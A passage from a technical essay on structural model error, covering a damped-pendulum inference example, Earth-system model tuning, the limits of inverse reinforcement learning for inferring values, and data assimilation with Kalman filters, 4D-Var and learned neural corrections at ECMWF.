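over ten seconds, and the task is to infer the amplitude $A$ and the frequency $\omega_0$. The real swing decays to 37 per cent of its starting size by the end. Averaged over the ten seconds, the factor $e^{-0.1t}$ is about 0.63, so the undamped curve that best fits a swing with a starting amplitude of 8 has an amplitude of about 5. The simulator's amplitudes run from 3.5 to 10, and a 5 in that range would surprise nobody.

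All six methods failed, with calibration scores between −0.42 and −0.47. Both versions of the new method scored −0.47, even though their posteriors were 96 and 98 per cent narrower than the prior. Both had been slightly underconfident when the only flaw was that real measurements were noisier than the simulated ones.

Part of the reason is that the error model can widen the simulator's output but not shift it, and damping shifts it. The deeper reason, according to O'Callaghan and colleagues, is that the unlabelled observations contain no signal that could separate damping from a genuinely smaller swing. Across 10,000 recordings, the apparent amplitudes would run from roughly 2.2 to 6.3 instead of 3.5 to 10. An analyst would notice that, but would see the same thing if real pendulums swung less widely than expected.

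Their claim holds for the summaries they used, not for the recordings themselves. The method compresses the 200 measured positions into five numbers, using a network trained to keep what matters for an undamped pendulum. A plot of any recording would show the swing dying away, so the compression discarded the evidence of damping. A model with a decay term, fitted to the raw positions, could have recovered the starting amplitude. The problem is still serious because people often have to work with summaries, and they choose them based on what the existing model needs.

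If only the summaries are available, choosing between the explanations requires other evidence. O'Callaghan and colleagues argue for paired calibration data, which are recordings whose true parameters have been measured separately. For example, releasing a few pendulums at a measured amplitude of 8 would expose the problem if the network estimated 5. They did not test this remedy in the pendulum experiment.

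### Dropping observations that no setting can match

Climate modellers face the same problem with dozens of parameters at once. They usually widen the tolerance for mismatch until some parameter settings pass, or look for a compromise among the targets. In *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026) argue for dropping some of the targets instead.

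Discarding accurate observations can improve a parameter estimate when the model cannot reproduce them. For example, a model might have one parameter between 0 and 1. Its first output equals the parameter, and the observed value is 0.5. Its second output is a fifth of the parameter, so it cannot exceed 0.2, but the observed value is 3. Least squares on the first target alone sets the parameter to 0.5. Least squares on both targets pushes it to its limit of 1, which raises the error in the first output from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the error in the second only from 2.9 to 2.8. The second observation is accurate, but the mismatch comes from the model's form, which fitting the parameter cannot correct. Yang and colleagues give a similar case and add that a compromise is acceptable when the second target is only slightly outside the model's range.

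The machine with friction behaves the same way. Fitting the frictionless model only to readings below $x = 1$, where friction matters least, gives an efficiency of 0.626, much closer to 0.65 than the 0.565 from fitting the whole range.

In Kennedy and O'Hagan's formula, keeping a target without a discrepancy term assumes that the model can match it perfectly. Dropping the target is equivalent to allowing a discrepancy of unlimited size, and widening the tolerance is equivalent to allowing a limited one.

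Yang and colleagues tested their method on a version of the Community Atmosphere Model, starting from 100 runs that differed in 34 parameters. The targets were six quantities, including rainfall, outgoing heat radiation and the effect of clouds on that radiation, each averaged over latitude bands. No run matched the observed global averages of both outgoing heat radiation and the clouds' effect on it.

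For each target they trained an emulator, a cheap statistical stand-in for the full model, on the two parameters that affected the target most. With emulators they could try a million settings. A setting passes if the observation $y$ lies within

$$|\,y - \mu\,| \le \tau\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{em}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the emulator's prediction, the two $\sigma$ terms are the uncertainties of the emulator and the observation, and $\tau$ is normally 2. The method drops a target if too few settings pass. It then looks for targets that no setting can satisfy together, and removes the one involved in the most conflicts until the rest agree. When nothing passes at all, it tries again with many more settings before blaming the model, since a small region of good settings is easy to miss in 34 dimensions.

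The second round included a comparison that bears on structural error. One version kept $\tau = 2$ and dropped any target that fewer than 5 per cent of settings could match. In the other, they raised $\tau$ to 2.5 and lowered the cutoff to 1 per cent, which kept more of the doubtful targets. One of these was rainfall between 45 and 50 degrees south, which alone confined one parameter, the size at which cloud ice turns into snow, to a narrow and apparently wrong range. With the looser tolerance, the simulated effect of clouds on heat radiation near 50 degrees north moved further from the observations, even though the spread between runs shrank.

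The stricter version produced a run with a smaller typical error than the standard model's default settings on all six target quantities. For example, the error in the clouds' effect on heat radiation was 4.43 watts per square metre, compared with 5.26 for the default settings. This is encouraging, but it is not an independent test, because the same observations were used to tune the runs and to evaluate them.

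The result has several limitations. A target that only 4 per cent of settings can match may be a symptom of structural error, but it may also be the most informative observation available, and the cutoff cannot distinguish these cases. Yang and colleagues accept this risk partly because neighbouring latitude bands carry similar information. Emulator uncertainty can also make an impossible target look reachable. Their method weights all the targets it keeps equally, so they explicitly decline to conclude that tolerating structural error does harm in methods that weight targets differently.

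### Inferring goals from behaviour

Efficiency and amplitude could at least be measured in another way, but inverse reinforcement learning estimates what an agent wants, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers have proposed the technique as a way for AI systems to learn human values. The data are the situations an agent was in and the actions it took. The parameter is a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. The part of the model most likely to be wrong is the behavioural model, the rule for how an agent with a given reward function acts.

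A wrong reward function that produces the right actions is often good enough for imitating an agent, but not for learning what the agent values. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the fitted reward function is correct. Steinhardt and Evans made this argument in an essay republished in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning. They list several things an observer can get wrong about a person, including the person's available actions, knowledge, and long-term plan. For example, if someone walks to a café without knowing it is closed, an observer who assumes that people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk.

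In Steinhardt and Evans's example of procrastination, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing raises it by an unknown reward $R$, and finishing later is slightly worse than finishing early. A rational agent would therefore do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans fed Alice's choices, one day at a time, to a model that assumes rational choice plus random noise. After she had waited six days, the model assigned a very high probability to $R$ being less than 1, which would mean that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did the work, the estimate of $R$ jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as mostly noise. A second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting,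 in which people give disproportionate weight to the immediate present. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

Here a better form solved the problem, but it may not be easy to tell which form is better. A person might spend 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small mistakes about how the plan unfolds would push its score below 99 per cent, and the model with the wrong account of the person's values would then score higher. That model would also predict that the person carries on with the boring work after a shortcut to the goal becomes available.

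Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. The way a student studies, for example, shows that the studying is for an exam, so a model that included this goal would make finer predictions and prove more accurate after all. They find the objection reasonable but not reassuring. In language modelling, researchers had expected models with built-in grammatical trees to beat models that treated a sentence as a chain of words, but the chain models predicted text better. That seems a fair reason to be cautious about using predictive accuracy to choose between theories of what somebody wants.

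In Steinhardt and Evans's last example, Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or convinced that he would relapse. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted to something he doesn't value. Both theories can predict the same actions, even in hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard algorithms would not find a person's true values even with unlimited data from randomly chosen hypothetical situations. This failure of identifiability is worse than the one with the pendulum because no separate instrument can measure what Bob values.

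*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a formal version of this kind of worry. The ambiguity behind this result appears when an agent is split into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. Bob's smoking fits a reward for smoking combined with a perfectly rational planner. It also fits the opposite reward combined with a planner that always picks the worst available action, or no preferences at all combined with a planner that just smokes. All three pairs produce the same action in every situation, so no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them.

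Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out absurd explanations of human behaviour, essentially because an absurd explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while an accurate one also has to specify particular biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, summarise the result as showing that an observer cannot learn a reward function and a behavioural model together from one data set with only a bias towards joint simplicity. The observer must also assume something about how people go wrong. An evaluator who infers an AI system's aims from its behaviour under test needs the same kind of assumption about the system.

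### Which wrong models of behaviour are harmless

If some assumption is unavoidable and every simple one is false, it matters which false ones still give the right answer. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for unlimited data. Let $R^*$ be the agent's true reward function and $g$ the way it really behaves, so that the observer sees the behaviour $g(R^*)$. The observer assumes a behavioural model $f$ and finds a reward function $R_h$ for which

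$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The wrong model is harmless if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Equivalence can mean that both reward functions have the same best policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

A common choice of $f$ is Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are more likely but not certain:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

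$Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose the real $\beta$ is 2 and the observer assumes 1. The observer will infer values of $Q$, and hence rewards, that are twice as large as they should be. Doubling every reward doesn't change any ranking, so the mistake does no harm, however wrong $\beta$ is.

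Skalse and Abate characterise exactly which mistakes several standard models tolerate:

| Assumed behaviour | Real behaviour the assumption tolerates | What the observer still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | The best policies |
| Boltzmann | Boltzmann with a different $\beta$ | The ranking of all policies |
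| Maximal causal entropy (the agent trades reward against keeping its actions random) | The same, with a different weight on randomness | The ranking of all policies |
| Perfectly optimal | None | Nothing guaranteed |

The first row covers the many imperfect decision-makers who choose the best action more often than any other. An observer who wrongly models them as Boltzmann-rational will still learn which policies are best for them. The last row fits the problem with Alice, whose observer started from rational choice, although that observer did allow for noise. Alice also falls outside the first row, since she failed to take the best action by her own reward function for eight consecutive days.

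All these models share a discount rate $\gamma$, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action. Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer has either of them wrong, none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward function has even the right best policies. At the time they thought that a nearly correct discount rate would presumably give a nearly correct answer, but they left the question open. In the 2024 paper they measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the same ranking of policies. They found that however small the error in the discount rate or the transition function, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, and they describe two functions that far apart as nearly unrelated.

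A made-up example shows how a tiny error can do this. Suppose a person can only walk through a room, with a reward of 960 for entering and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later. To an agent with $\gamma = 0.96$, the trip is worth $960 - 0.96 \times 1000 = 0$. An observer who assumes this discount rate can add the pair of rewards to any hypothesis, or remove it, without changing the fit to the behaviour. If the person's real rate is 0.95, the same pair is worth $960 - 950 = 10$. If everything else this person cares about is worth 1 or 2, an inferred reward function that includes the pair ranks walking through the room above all of it. Making the reward and penalty a thousand times larger would let an error a thousand times smaller have the same effect, so no error in $\gamma$ is too small to matter. The same problem can arise with transition probabilities. A prize of 1,000 and a loss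 of 1,000 cancel out at assumed odds of 50 to 50, but are worth 20 if the real odds are 51 to 49.

Skalse and Abate also proved that a small error in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If one agent slightly prefers an option and another slightly prefers to avoid it, they act almost identically although their preferences are opposed. For the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can therefore lead to a nearly reversed reward function.

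These are worst cases and shouldn't be read as typical errors. The room example depends on enormous rewards that almost cancel, so, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, it doesn't apply to an observer who rules out such reward functions. If the observer knew, for instance, that only one kind of event carries reward, a wrong discount rate could become harmless, because it would no longer affect which policies are best. But the restriction has to be true of the person, and the behaviour being fitted can't confirm it. It plays the same role here as knowing that friction vanishes at low effort does for the machine. Some error in the discount rate is close to certain, since published estimates of how steeply people discount the future differ widely.

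## How data assimilation handles model error

Weather forecasters use data assimilation to keep correcting a running model with new observations, rather than fitting it once as in the examples so far. They do this because small errors in the estimate of today's atmosphere grow into large ones within days. The corrections can keep the estimated state close to reality even when the model's form is wrong. They also leave a record, and corrections that keep going in one direction are evidence that the model omits something.

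### The forecast-correct cycle

Suppose we track a single number, such as the water level in a basin. At each step we have an estimate $m_{t-1}$ with variance $P_{t-1}$. The model turns it into a forecast $f_t$ with variance $F_t$. Then an observation $y_t$ arrives, with noise variance $R$, and the Kalman filter, the standard method for this problem, combines the two:

$$m_t = f_t + K_t\,(y_t - f_t), \qquad K_t = \frac{F_t}{F_t + R}, \qquad P_t = (1-K_t)\,F_t$$

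The Kalman gain $K_t$ is the fraction of the gap between forecast and observation by which the filter moves its estimate. If the two are equally uncertain, the estimate moves halfway to the observation. If the forecast has a hundredth of the observation's variance, the estimate moves about a hundredth of the way. Forecasters call the gap $y_t - f_t$ the innovation, the corrected estimate the analysis, and the correction the analysis increment. In a weather model these are very large vectors and the variances are matrices, but the rule has the same form.

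The forecast variance depends on how large an error we think the model makes in one step. For a model that predicts no change, it is $F_t = P_{t-1} + Q$, where $P_{t-1}$ is the variance of the previous estimate and $Q$ is the model-error covariance, here a single number. Smyl describes the choice of $Q$ as crucial. If $Q$ is too small, the filter becomes overconfident, and if it is too large, the filter gives the model's forecast too little weight.

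### A model that omits a drift

Let the true level rise by $b$ at every step while the model predicts no change, and let $R = 1$. The model has no drift term, so this error is structural.

Assume first that the model is perfect, which means $Q = 0$, and start from a flat prior. The gain is then 1 for the first observation, 1/2 for the second and $1/t$ for the $t$-th, so the estimate is the running mean of the observations. For a constant level nothing could be better. For a rising level, the mean describes the middle of the record, and the estimate lags behind the truth by

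$$\text{lag} = \frac{b\,(t-1)}{2}$$

With $b = 0.1$, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise, the estimate is most accurate after six observations, with a typical error of 0.48. After 100 observations, the lag is 4.95 and the filter's computed standard deviation is 0.1. The observations now lie about 5 above the forecast, but a gain of 1/100 moves the estimate by only 0.05, half as far as the truth moves in the same step. Engineers call this filter divergence. The computed uncertainty shrinks until new observations have almost no effect, while the real error grows. The arithmetic is the same for Zhang and Li's decaying instrument, except that the instrument drifted and the measured quantity stayed constant.

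A positive $Q$ stops the gain from falling to zero. The gain settles where each correction removes as much variance as the next forecast adds, which for $R = 1$ means $K^2/(1-K) = Q$. The lag settles as well. At each step the truth moves ahead by $b$ and the correction closes a share $K$ of the gap, so

$$\text{lag} = (1-K)(\text{lag} + b) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{lag} = b\,\frac{1-K}{K}$$

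| Assumed $Q$ | Gain | Lag | Noise in the estimate (s.d.) | Typical error if $b = 0.1$ | S.d. the filter reports | Average error of a ten-step forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, after 100 observations | 0.010 | $49.5b$ | 0.10 | 4.95 | 0.10 | $59.5b$ |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | $9.5b$ | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.31 | $19.5b$ |
| 0.11 | 0.281 | $2.6b$ | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | $12.6b$ |
| 1 | 0.618 | $0.62b$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 | $10.6b$ |

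A larger $Q$ reduces the lag but lets more observation noise into the estimate, and for this drift the best compromise is a $Q$ of about 0.11. No choice of $Q$ improves the forecast much. A ten-step forecast adds $10b$ to the error in every row, because the filter corrects the state but not the model.

With $b = 0.1$, an analyst who measured the model's squared error per step would get exactly 0.01. Setting $Q$ to that value, as in the row for $Q = 0.01$, would leave the estimate lagging by three of the filter's own standard deviations. This happens because $Q$ represents independent errors, which partly cancel, while the model's error is a steady drift. Over 100 steps, independent errors of size 0.1 add up to about 1, while a drift of 0.1 adds up to 10. A 2011 report by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also stressed the mean part of model error, based on experiments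 with a simplified atmosphere and with a system that assimilated only historical readings of surface pressure.

### Estimating the drift as well

The lag disappears if we add the drift $d$ to the quantities that the filter estimates:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + d_{t-1}, \qquad d_t = d_{t-1}$$

The drift $d$ is not observed directly, so the filter estimates it from forecast errors. When the estimate of $d$ is too low, the forecasts are repeatedly too low, and each correction raises the estimates of both $d$ and the level. Assuming no model error and a flat prior, this filter fits a straight line to the observations. After 100 observations, its errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for the level and 0.0035 for the drift. Its ten-step forecast has a typical error of 0.23, whereas every filter in the table misses by more than 1 on average.

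Replacing the constant level with a straight line changes the model's structure, and the data then determine the line's level and slope. More observations now improve the estimate instead of making it worse. If the level were actually constant, however, the straight line's estimate would have about four times the variance of the running mean. If the drift later reverses, the straight line fails in the same way the mean did, and the analyst needs a positive $Q$ for the drift itself.

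### Inflating the uncertainty

Weather forecasters often represent a forecast's uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of model runs that start from slightly different states. If the runs agree too closely, the gain is too small, so forecasters artificially spread them apart. *Accounting for model error in ensemble variational data assimilation* (Bocquet, Finn and Cheng, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. Multiplicative inflation multiplies each run's distance from the ensemble mean by a factor. Additive inflation adds a random perturbation to each run, drawn for example from past differences between atmospheric states.

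In the scalar case, multiplying the forecast variance by $\rho$ at every step gives a steady gain of $1 - 1/\rho$ and a lag of $b/(\rho - 1)$. Increasing the spread by 5 per cent makes $\rho$ about 1.10 and the lag $9.8b$, close to the lag with $Q = 0.01$. So inflation prevents divergence, but it does not change the $10b$ that the forecast adds.

The two kinds of inflation differ when there is more than one variable. If all the runs have the same humidity because the model omits a process that would have made them differ, stretching the spread leaves it at zero. A random push can create spread there, but someone has to decide which variables to push and in what pattern, which is the same decision as choosing $Q$. Smyl calls all of these implicit treatments because they include the model's error in the stated uncertainty without changing its equations. He adds that an ensemble can also be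 too narrow because it has few members, so an inflation factor that works well is poor evidence about the size of the model's error.

### What the innovations reveal

If the model and the assumed variances are right, the innovations average zero, have variance $F + R$, and are uncorrelated from one step to the next. Anyone running a filter can check this without knowing the true state.

In the drift example, the average innovation is $b/K$. With $b = 0.1$ and $Q = 0.01$, it is 1.05. Under the filter's assumptions, the average of 100 innovations should be within about 0.2 of zero, so the check clearly reveals the drift. With $Q = 1$, the average is only 0.16. The filter assumes a standard deviation of 1.6 for a single innovation, so an average of 0.16 over 100 steps is within the expected range. A large $Q$ can therefore hide a drift from this check. A check of the innovations' spread would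 still find a problem, because their actual standard deviation is only about 1.2. An analyst who reduces $Q$ to correct this mismatch will then see the shifted average.

The increments show the drift more directly. The average increment is the gain $K$ times the average innovation $b/K$, which is $b$. So for any positive $Q$, once the filter has settled, the average increment equals the movement that the model leaves out at each step. Methods that learn a model's error therefore often learn it from increments.

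However, a gauge that drifts upwards by $b$ per step while the level stays constant produces exactly the same record, as in the sinking pier example.

Correcting the data for an error that is actually in the model makes the estimate worse. If the analyst attributes the average innovation of 1.05 to a faulty gauge and subtracts it from every later reading, the estimate moves down with the readings and its lag grows from 0.95 to 2.0. Once the filter has settled again, the average innovation is still 1.05, because the model still lacks the drift that caused it, so each repeated correction pushes the estimate further from the truth. Lecture slides from the French research centre CERFACS (2017) warn weather forecasters that correcting good data to compensate for a faulty model biases the analysis, reinforces the model's error and worsens the fit to other good observations.

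### Strong and weak constraints

Many weather centres use a method called 4D-Var, short for four-dimensional variational assimilation. The Kalman filter takes in one observation time after another. 4D-Var takes all the observations in a window of several hours and searches for the starting state whose forecast fits them best. Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2022), in *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework*, give the standard version as a cost to minimise:

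$$J_{\text{strong}}(x_0) = \tfrac12 \|x_0 - x_0^b\|^2_{B^{-1}} + \tfrac12 \sum_{k=0}^{L} \|y_k - H_k(M_{k:0}(x_0))\|^2_{R_k^{-1}}$$

The first term penalises starting states far from $x_0^b$, the forecast carried over from the previous window, and $B$ is the covariance of that forecast's errors. In the second term, $M_{k:0}$ runs the model from the start of the window to time $k$, and $H_k$ converts the model's state into what an instrument would measure, such as the radiation reaching a satellite. Each double-bar expression is the matrix version of a squared error divided by its assumed variance. Forecasters call this the strong-constraint version because every candidate trajectory must be an exact run of the model, which is equivalent to setting $Q = 0$ inside the window.

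For the basin with the missing drift, if nothing is carried over from the previous window, strong-constraint 4D-Var gives the average of the observations in the window. The longer the window, the further this estimate lags behind the true state at the window's end. In real systems, the assumption of a perfect model similarly restricts the window to roughly 12 hours, according to *Weak Constraints 4D-Var* (Trémolet, 2012).

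Weak-constraint 4D-Var lets the state depart from the model's path at each step, at a cost:

$$J_{\text{weak}}(x_0,\dots,x_L) = \tfrac12 \|x_0 - x_0^b\|^2_{B^{-1}} + \tfrac12 \sum_{k=0}^{L} \|y_k - H_k(x_k)\|^2_{R_k^{-1}} + \tfrac12 \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \|x_{k+1} - M_{k+1:k}(x_k) - w_k^b\|^2_{Q_k^{-1}}$$

Here $w_k^b$ is a prior guess at the model's error, often zero, and $Q_k$ sets the penalty for departing from that guess. The search now covers a full atmospheric state for every step of the window. To shrink the search, ECMWF's version assumes that the error $w$ is constant within each window, so each step becomes $x_{k+1} = M_{k+1:k}(x_k) + w$. It uses the $w$ from one window as the prior guess for the next. In the basin, this is the filter with the drift added, which fits a straight line in each window.

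### The cold stratosphere at ECMWF

Strong-constraint 4D-Var is designed for errors that are random and average zero, as Laloyaux, Bonavita and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards an unbiased stratospheric analysis*. ECMWF's model had errors in the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, that did not average zero. Slides by ECMWF's Holm show one of them, a cold bias above regions of strong convection, and attribute it to gravity waves missing from the model. (These are waves in the air that buoyancy sustains, like ripples on water.)

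ECMWF needed several attempts to correct such errors. *Model-error estimation in 4D-Var* (2007) reports that an early weak-constraint version found some known model errors and improved the fit to observations, but also counted part of the observations' bias as model error. The estimated error changed so quickly that it was useless for correcting forecasts beyond the first few days. Laloyaux and Bonavita (2020) say in *Improving the handling of model bias in data assimilation* that ECMWF then ran a weak-constraint version for some years without significant benefit to its analyses or forecasts.

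A starting state that is too cold and a model that steadily cools the air both produce forecasts that are too cold. The cost function divides the misfit between these two sources of error according to $B$ and $Q$, and if these matrices describe similar patterns, the division is close to arbitrary. Laloyaux (2021) describes the remedy as a separation of scales, in which starting-state errors and model errors have different typical sizes in space. That is an extra assumption about the form of the missing process.

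This version has corrected stratospheric bias in ECMWF's main forecasting system since 30 June 2020. In a talk with the same title as the 2020 paper, Laloyaux reported that it cut the bias between analysis and observations by up to 50 per cent for all observations sensitive to stratospheric temperature. ECMWF's *How to reduce the influence of model bias* reports a reduction of up to 0.25°C at certain altitudes, based on a comparison with weather balloons between October 2018 and May 2019.

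The method needs observations accurate enough to use without correction. Laloyaux calls these anchoring data and considers the need for them indisputable. The main source is GPS radio occultation, which derives temperature from how the atmosphere bends signals between satellites. These measurements serve the same purpose as the yearly survey of the pier. Without them, the system could not distinguish a model that is too cold from satellite instruments that read too warm.

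Holm's slides also report a test relevant to the ten-step forecast. Normally the estimated error $w$ corrects the model only during data assimilation, and the ten-day forecast runs without it. When ECMWF kept applying $w$ throughout the ten days, the mean temperature error at 70 hPa, about 18 km up, stopped growing. The basin behaves the same way once its forecast includes the estimated drift. The correction works here because the bias is large and changes slowly, so today's estimate still holds next week. The 2007 estimates varied too rapidly to be used this way.

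ECMWF also reduced the bias in the model itself. Laloyaux, Polichtchouk and Dahoui note in *Reviewing weak-constraint 4D-Var in the stratosphere* that the same June 2020 upgrade made the model's vertical interpolation more accurate, which changed how it moves heat and moisture through the air. ECMWF then used weak-constraint 4D-Var to correct the bias that remained.

### Learning the correction with a neural network

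A constant $w$ holds only for the window in which 4D-Var estimated it. If the model's error depends on the weather, a function of the state can do better. Farchi and colleagues add a neural network $\mathcal F$ with parameters $p$ to the physical model:

$$x_{k+1} = M_{k+1:k}(x_k) + \mathcal{F}(p, x_k)$$

The network that corrects model error can be trained offline or online. Offline training fits it to stored analysis increments, without running the weather model. In online training, 4D-Var estimates the network's parameters $p$ together with the starting state, so the network learns from observations while the weather model runs with its correction applied. A 2022 paper compared the two methods in a simplified two-layer atmosphere and found that online training gave the more accurate correction.

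Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues moved on to ECMWF's real forecasting model in *Online model error correction with neural networks* (2024). Their network has 1.2 million parameters and treats each vertical column of air separately. It corrects temperature, surface pressure and wind on a coarse global grid of 16 by 31 points, because earlier work had found that only large-scale errors are predictable. They trained it offline on analyses from 2017 to 2020. On later data, it removed about a quarter of the mean squared increment for temperature, but only about 8 per cent for divergence, which measures air flowing out of a region.

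Offline scores at this stage can mislead. Farchi and colleagues trained one network to predict the next increment from the previous analysis, and another to predict it from the forecast that the increment corrects. Their offline scores were almost identical. In forecasts, the first network reduced errors in the large-scale pressure pattern by 1 to 2 per cent, and the second increased them. An evaluator who judges the networks by their offline scores uses a model in which better predictions of increments mean better forecasts, and that model was wrong for the second network.

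The other result is that the offline network increased temperature errors on the test data between 100 and 10 hPa, roughly 16 to 31 km up. Farchi and colleagues think the most likely cause is that most of its training data came from strong-constraint 4D-Var, while all of the test data came from the weak-constraint version. The basin example supports this explanation, because once a filter estimates the drift, its average increment falls from $b$ to zero, and the increments no longer contain the error that the network is supposed to learn.

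Online training from June to August 2022 then cut temperature errors above 100 hPa by up to 30 per cent compared with the offline network. Below that level, it made almost no difference when Farchi and colleagues scored the forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis. Even a network with no offline training learned the stratospheric errors within the three months. Measured against independent observations, the full system's forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground were also better than those of ordinary weak-constraint 4D-Var, by about 1 per cent in the northern hemisphere and up to 2 per cent in the tropics.

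These scores came from the same summer in which the network was learning. In *Batched NN 4D-Var*, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains carry over to another year. They trained on observations from 2024 and scored forecasts throughout 2025:

| Training | Forecasts during 2024 | Forecasts for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, on increments from 2017–2021 | Better than no correction | Errors up to about 4 per cent smaller than with no correction |
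| Online, in order of date, 48-hour windows | Errors over 10 per cent smaller in some cases | Worse the longer the training ran |
| Online, random batches of eight 48-hour windows | Not applicable | Better as training went on |

The 10 per cent in the middle row is less impressive than it looks because each forecast started three hours into a 48-hour window, so the network had already learned from observations of the forecast's first 45 hours. But having seen those observations can't explain why the 2025 forecasts kept getting worse. Two other sequential runs with ordinary 12-hour windows failed on 2025 in the same way.

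Farchi and colleagues' explanation is that the model's error changes with the season and the type of weather, and a network trained in date order keeps adjusting to the latest conditions. Like a high-gain filter, it follows recent data closely and retains little of what came before. To retain more, it would have to take smaller steps and so learn more slowly. Batched training avoids this trade-off by drawing windows from the whole year in random order and averaging the updates from eight of them, so the seasonal swings partly cancel and the persistent error remains.

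The step size may have contributed to the failure. In the 2024 paper, Farchi and colleagues saw signs of overfitting when they assumed a standard deviation of 0.001 for the network's parameters, and they preferred 0.0005. The 2026 runs used 0.001. But the batched runs also used 0.001 and still improved, so the order and averaging of the windows must matter a good deal.

The batched network improved forecasts without smoothing the weather, a common way for learned models to lower their average error. The kinetic energy of its winds was visually indistinguishable from that of the uncorrected model. However, the correction has a serious gap in the tropics. Farchi and colleagues switched it off between 30 degrees north and south, half of the Earth's surface, because it made forecasts there worse. They suspect that the network needs humidity as an input or output, updates more often than every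 three hours, and data from neighbouring columns. If they are right about humidity or neighbouring columns, the correction has a structural error of its own, which more years of the same training data would not remove.

### Replacing Q with a generator

Data assimilation usually treats model error as Gaussian, with the same covariance matrix $Q$ in every situation. But an omitted process might have no effect on the atmosphere on most days and a strong effect on a few, depending on the weather.

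Bocquet and colleagues replace the bell curve with a learned generator. They train a neural network on pairs of successive states to produce a plausible next state from the current state $x_0$ and a list of random numbers $\varepsilon$. Different values of $\varepsilon$ give different next states, and their spread can take any shape and can depend on $x_0$. Assimilation then searches for the starting state and the random numbers together:

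$$J(x_0, \varepsilon) = \tfrac12\|x_0 - x_0^a\|^2_{P^{-1}} + \tfrac12\|y_1 - H(\mathcal{M}(x_0,\varepsilon))\|^2_{R^{-1}} + \tfrac12\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

Here $x_0^a$ is the previous analysis and $P$ is its covariance. The last term penalizes unlikely random numbers, much as the $Q$ term penalized large model errors. If the generator only adds Gaussian noise to a fixed model, the formula reduces to the ordinary one with $Q$.

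They tested the generator on two small chaotic systems. One has three variables and random noise that grows with the size of the variables. The comparison method used the exact equations without the noise, plus a Gaussian $Q$ and an inflation factor, both tuned for accuracy. When observations were far apart in time and one variable was unobserved, the generator's typical error was about 2.5 and the tuned method's was about 3.2. When all three variables were observed, with the same time between observations, the two methods had similar errors. So the better description of model error helped most where observations could not correct the state directly.

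The other system is closer to the problem of an omitted process. It has 160 variables, but the forecast model contains only 40 large-scale ones, which the omitted small-scale variables keep disturbing. When all 40 were observed, the generator's error was about 0.17, compared with 0.20 for a version of the method with its random numbers fixed at zero. The error with the tuned $Q$ fell between these two, and a filter that relied on inflation alone did worst. This supports the view that even a crude description of the model's error is better than extra uncertainty with no particular form.

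These conditions are easy for a learner because the generator trained on simulated trajectories of the true system. A weather centre has only analyses, which contain errors from the model it wants to correct. Bocquet and colleagues also caution that the generator's spread does not measure whether the generator is right. In one test with the larger system, the ensemble's spread was only about 77 per cent of its error when it estimated the state one step back.

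### What corrections cannot separate

All the learned corrections depend on what the increments or observations contain. According to Bocquet and colleagues, increments can mix model error, observation bias, mismatches between what an instrument measures and what a grid cell represents, and faults in the assimilation system. A network trained on increments learns to reproduce this mixture. If it then corrects the forecast for a satellite's bias, the forecast becomes less accurate but scores better against that satellite's observations.

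Weather centres use variational bias correction to adjust for bias in the observations and weak-constraint 4D-Var to adjust for bias in the model. Francis (2023) points out that each method can work when only its own kind of bias is present, but describes how the two biases interact as an open problem. Anchoring observations help only where they are available. GPS radio occultation, one source of them, works well between about 10 and 50 km, which partly explains why the clearest successes have been in the stratosphere.

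These methods cannot learn about a process that left no trace in the observations. Suppose the port runs the straight-line filter on the difference between its gauge and its tide table, and the first 10,000 readings all come from calm days. The innovations average zero and pass every check. The filter correctly finds no drift, and its gain has fallen to about 0.0004. When the first storm raises the water by two metres, the next correction moves the estimate by less than a millimetre. A larger $Q$ would let the estimate follow the surge once it had begun, but the next day's forecast would still not account for wind.

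## Whether a small structural error ruins a probability forecast

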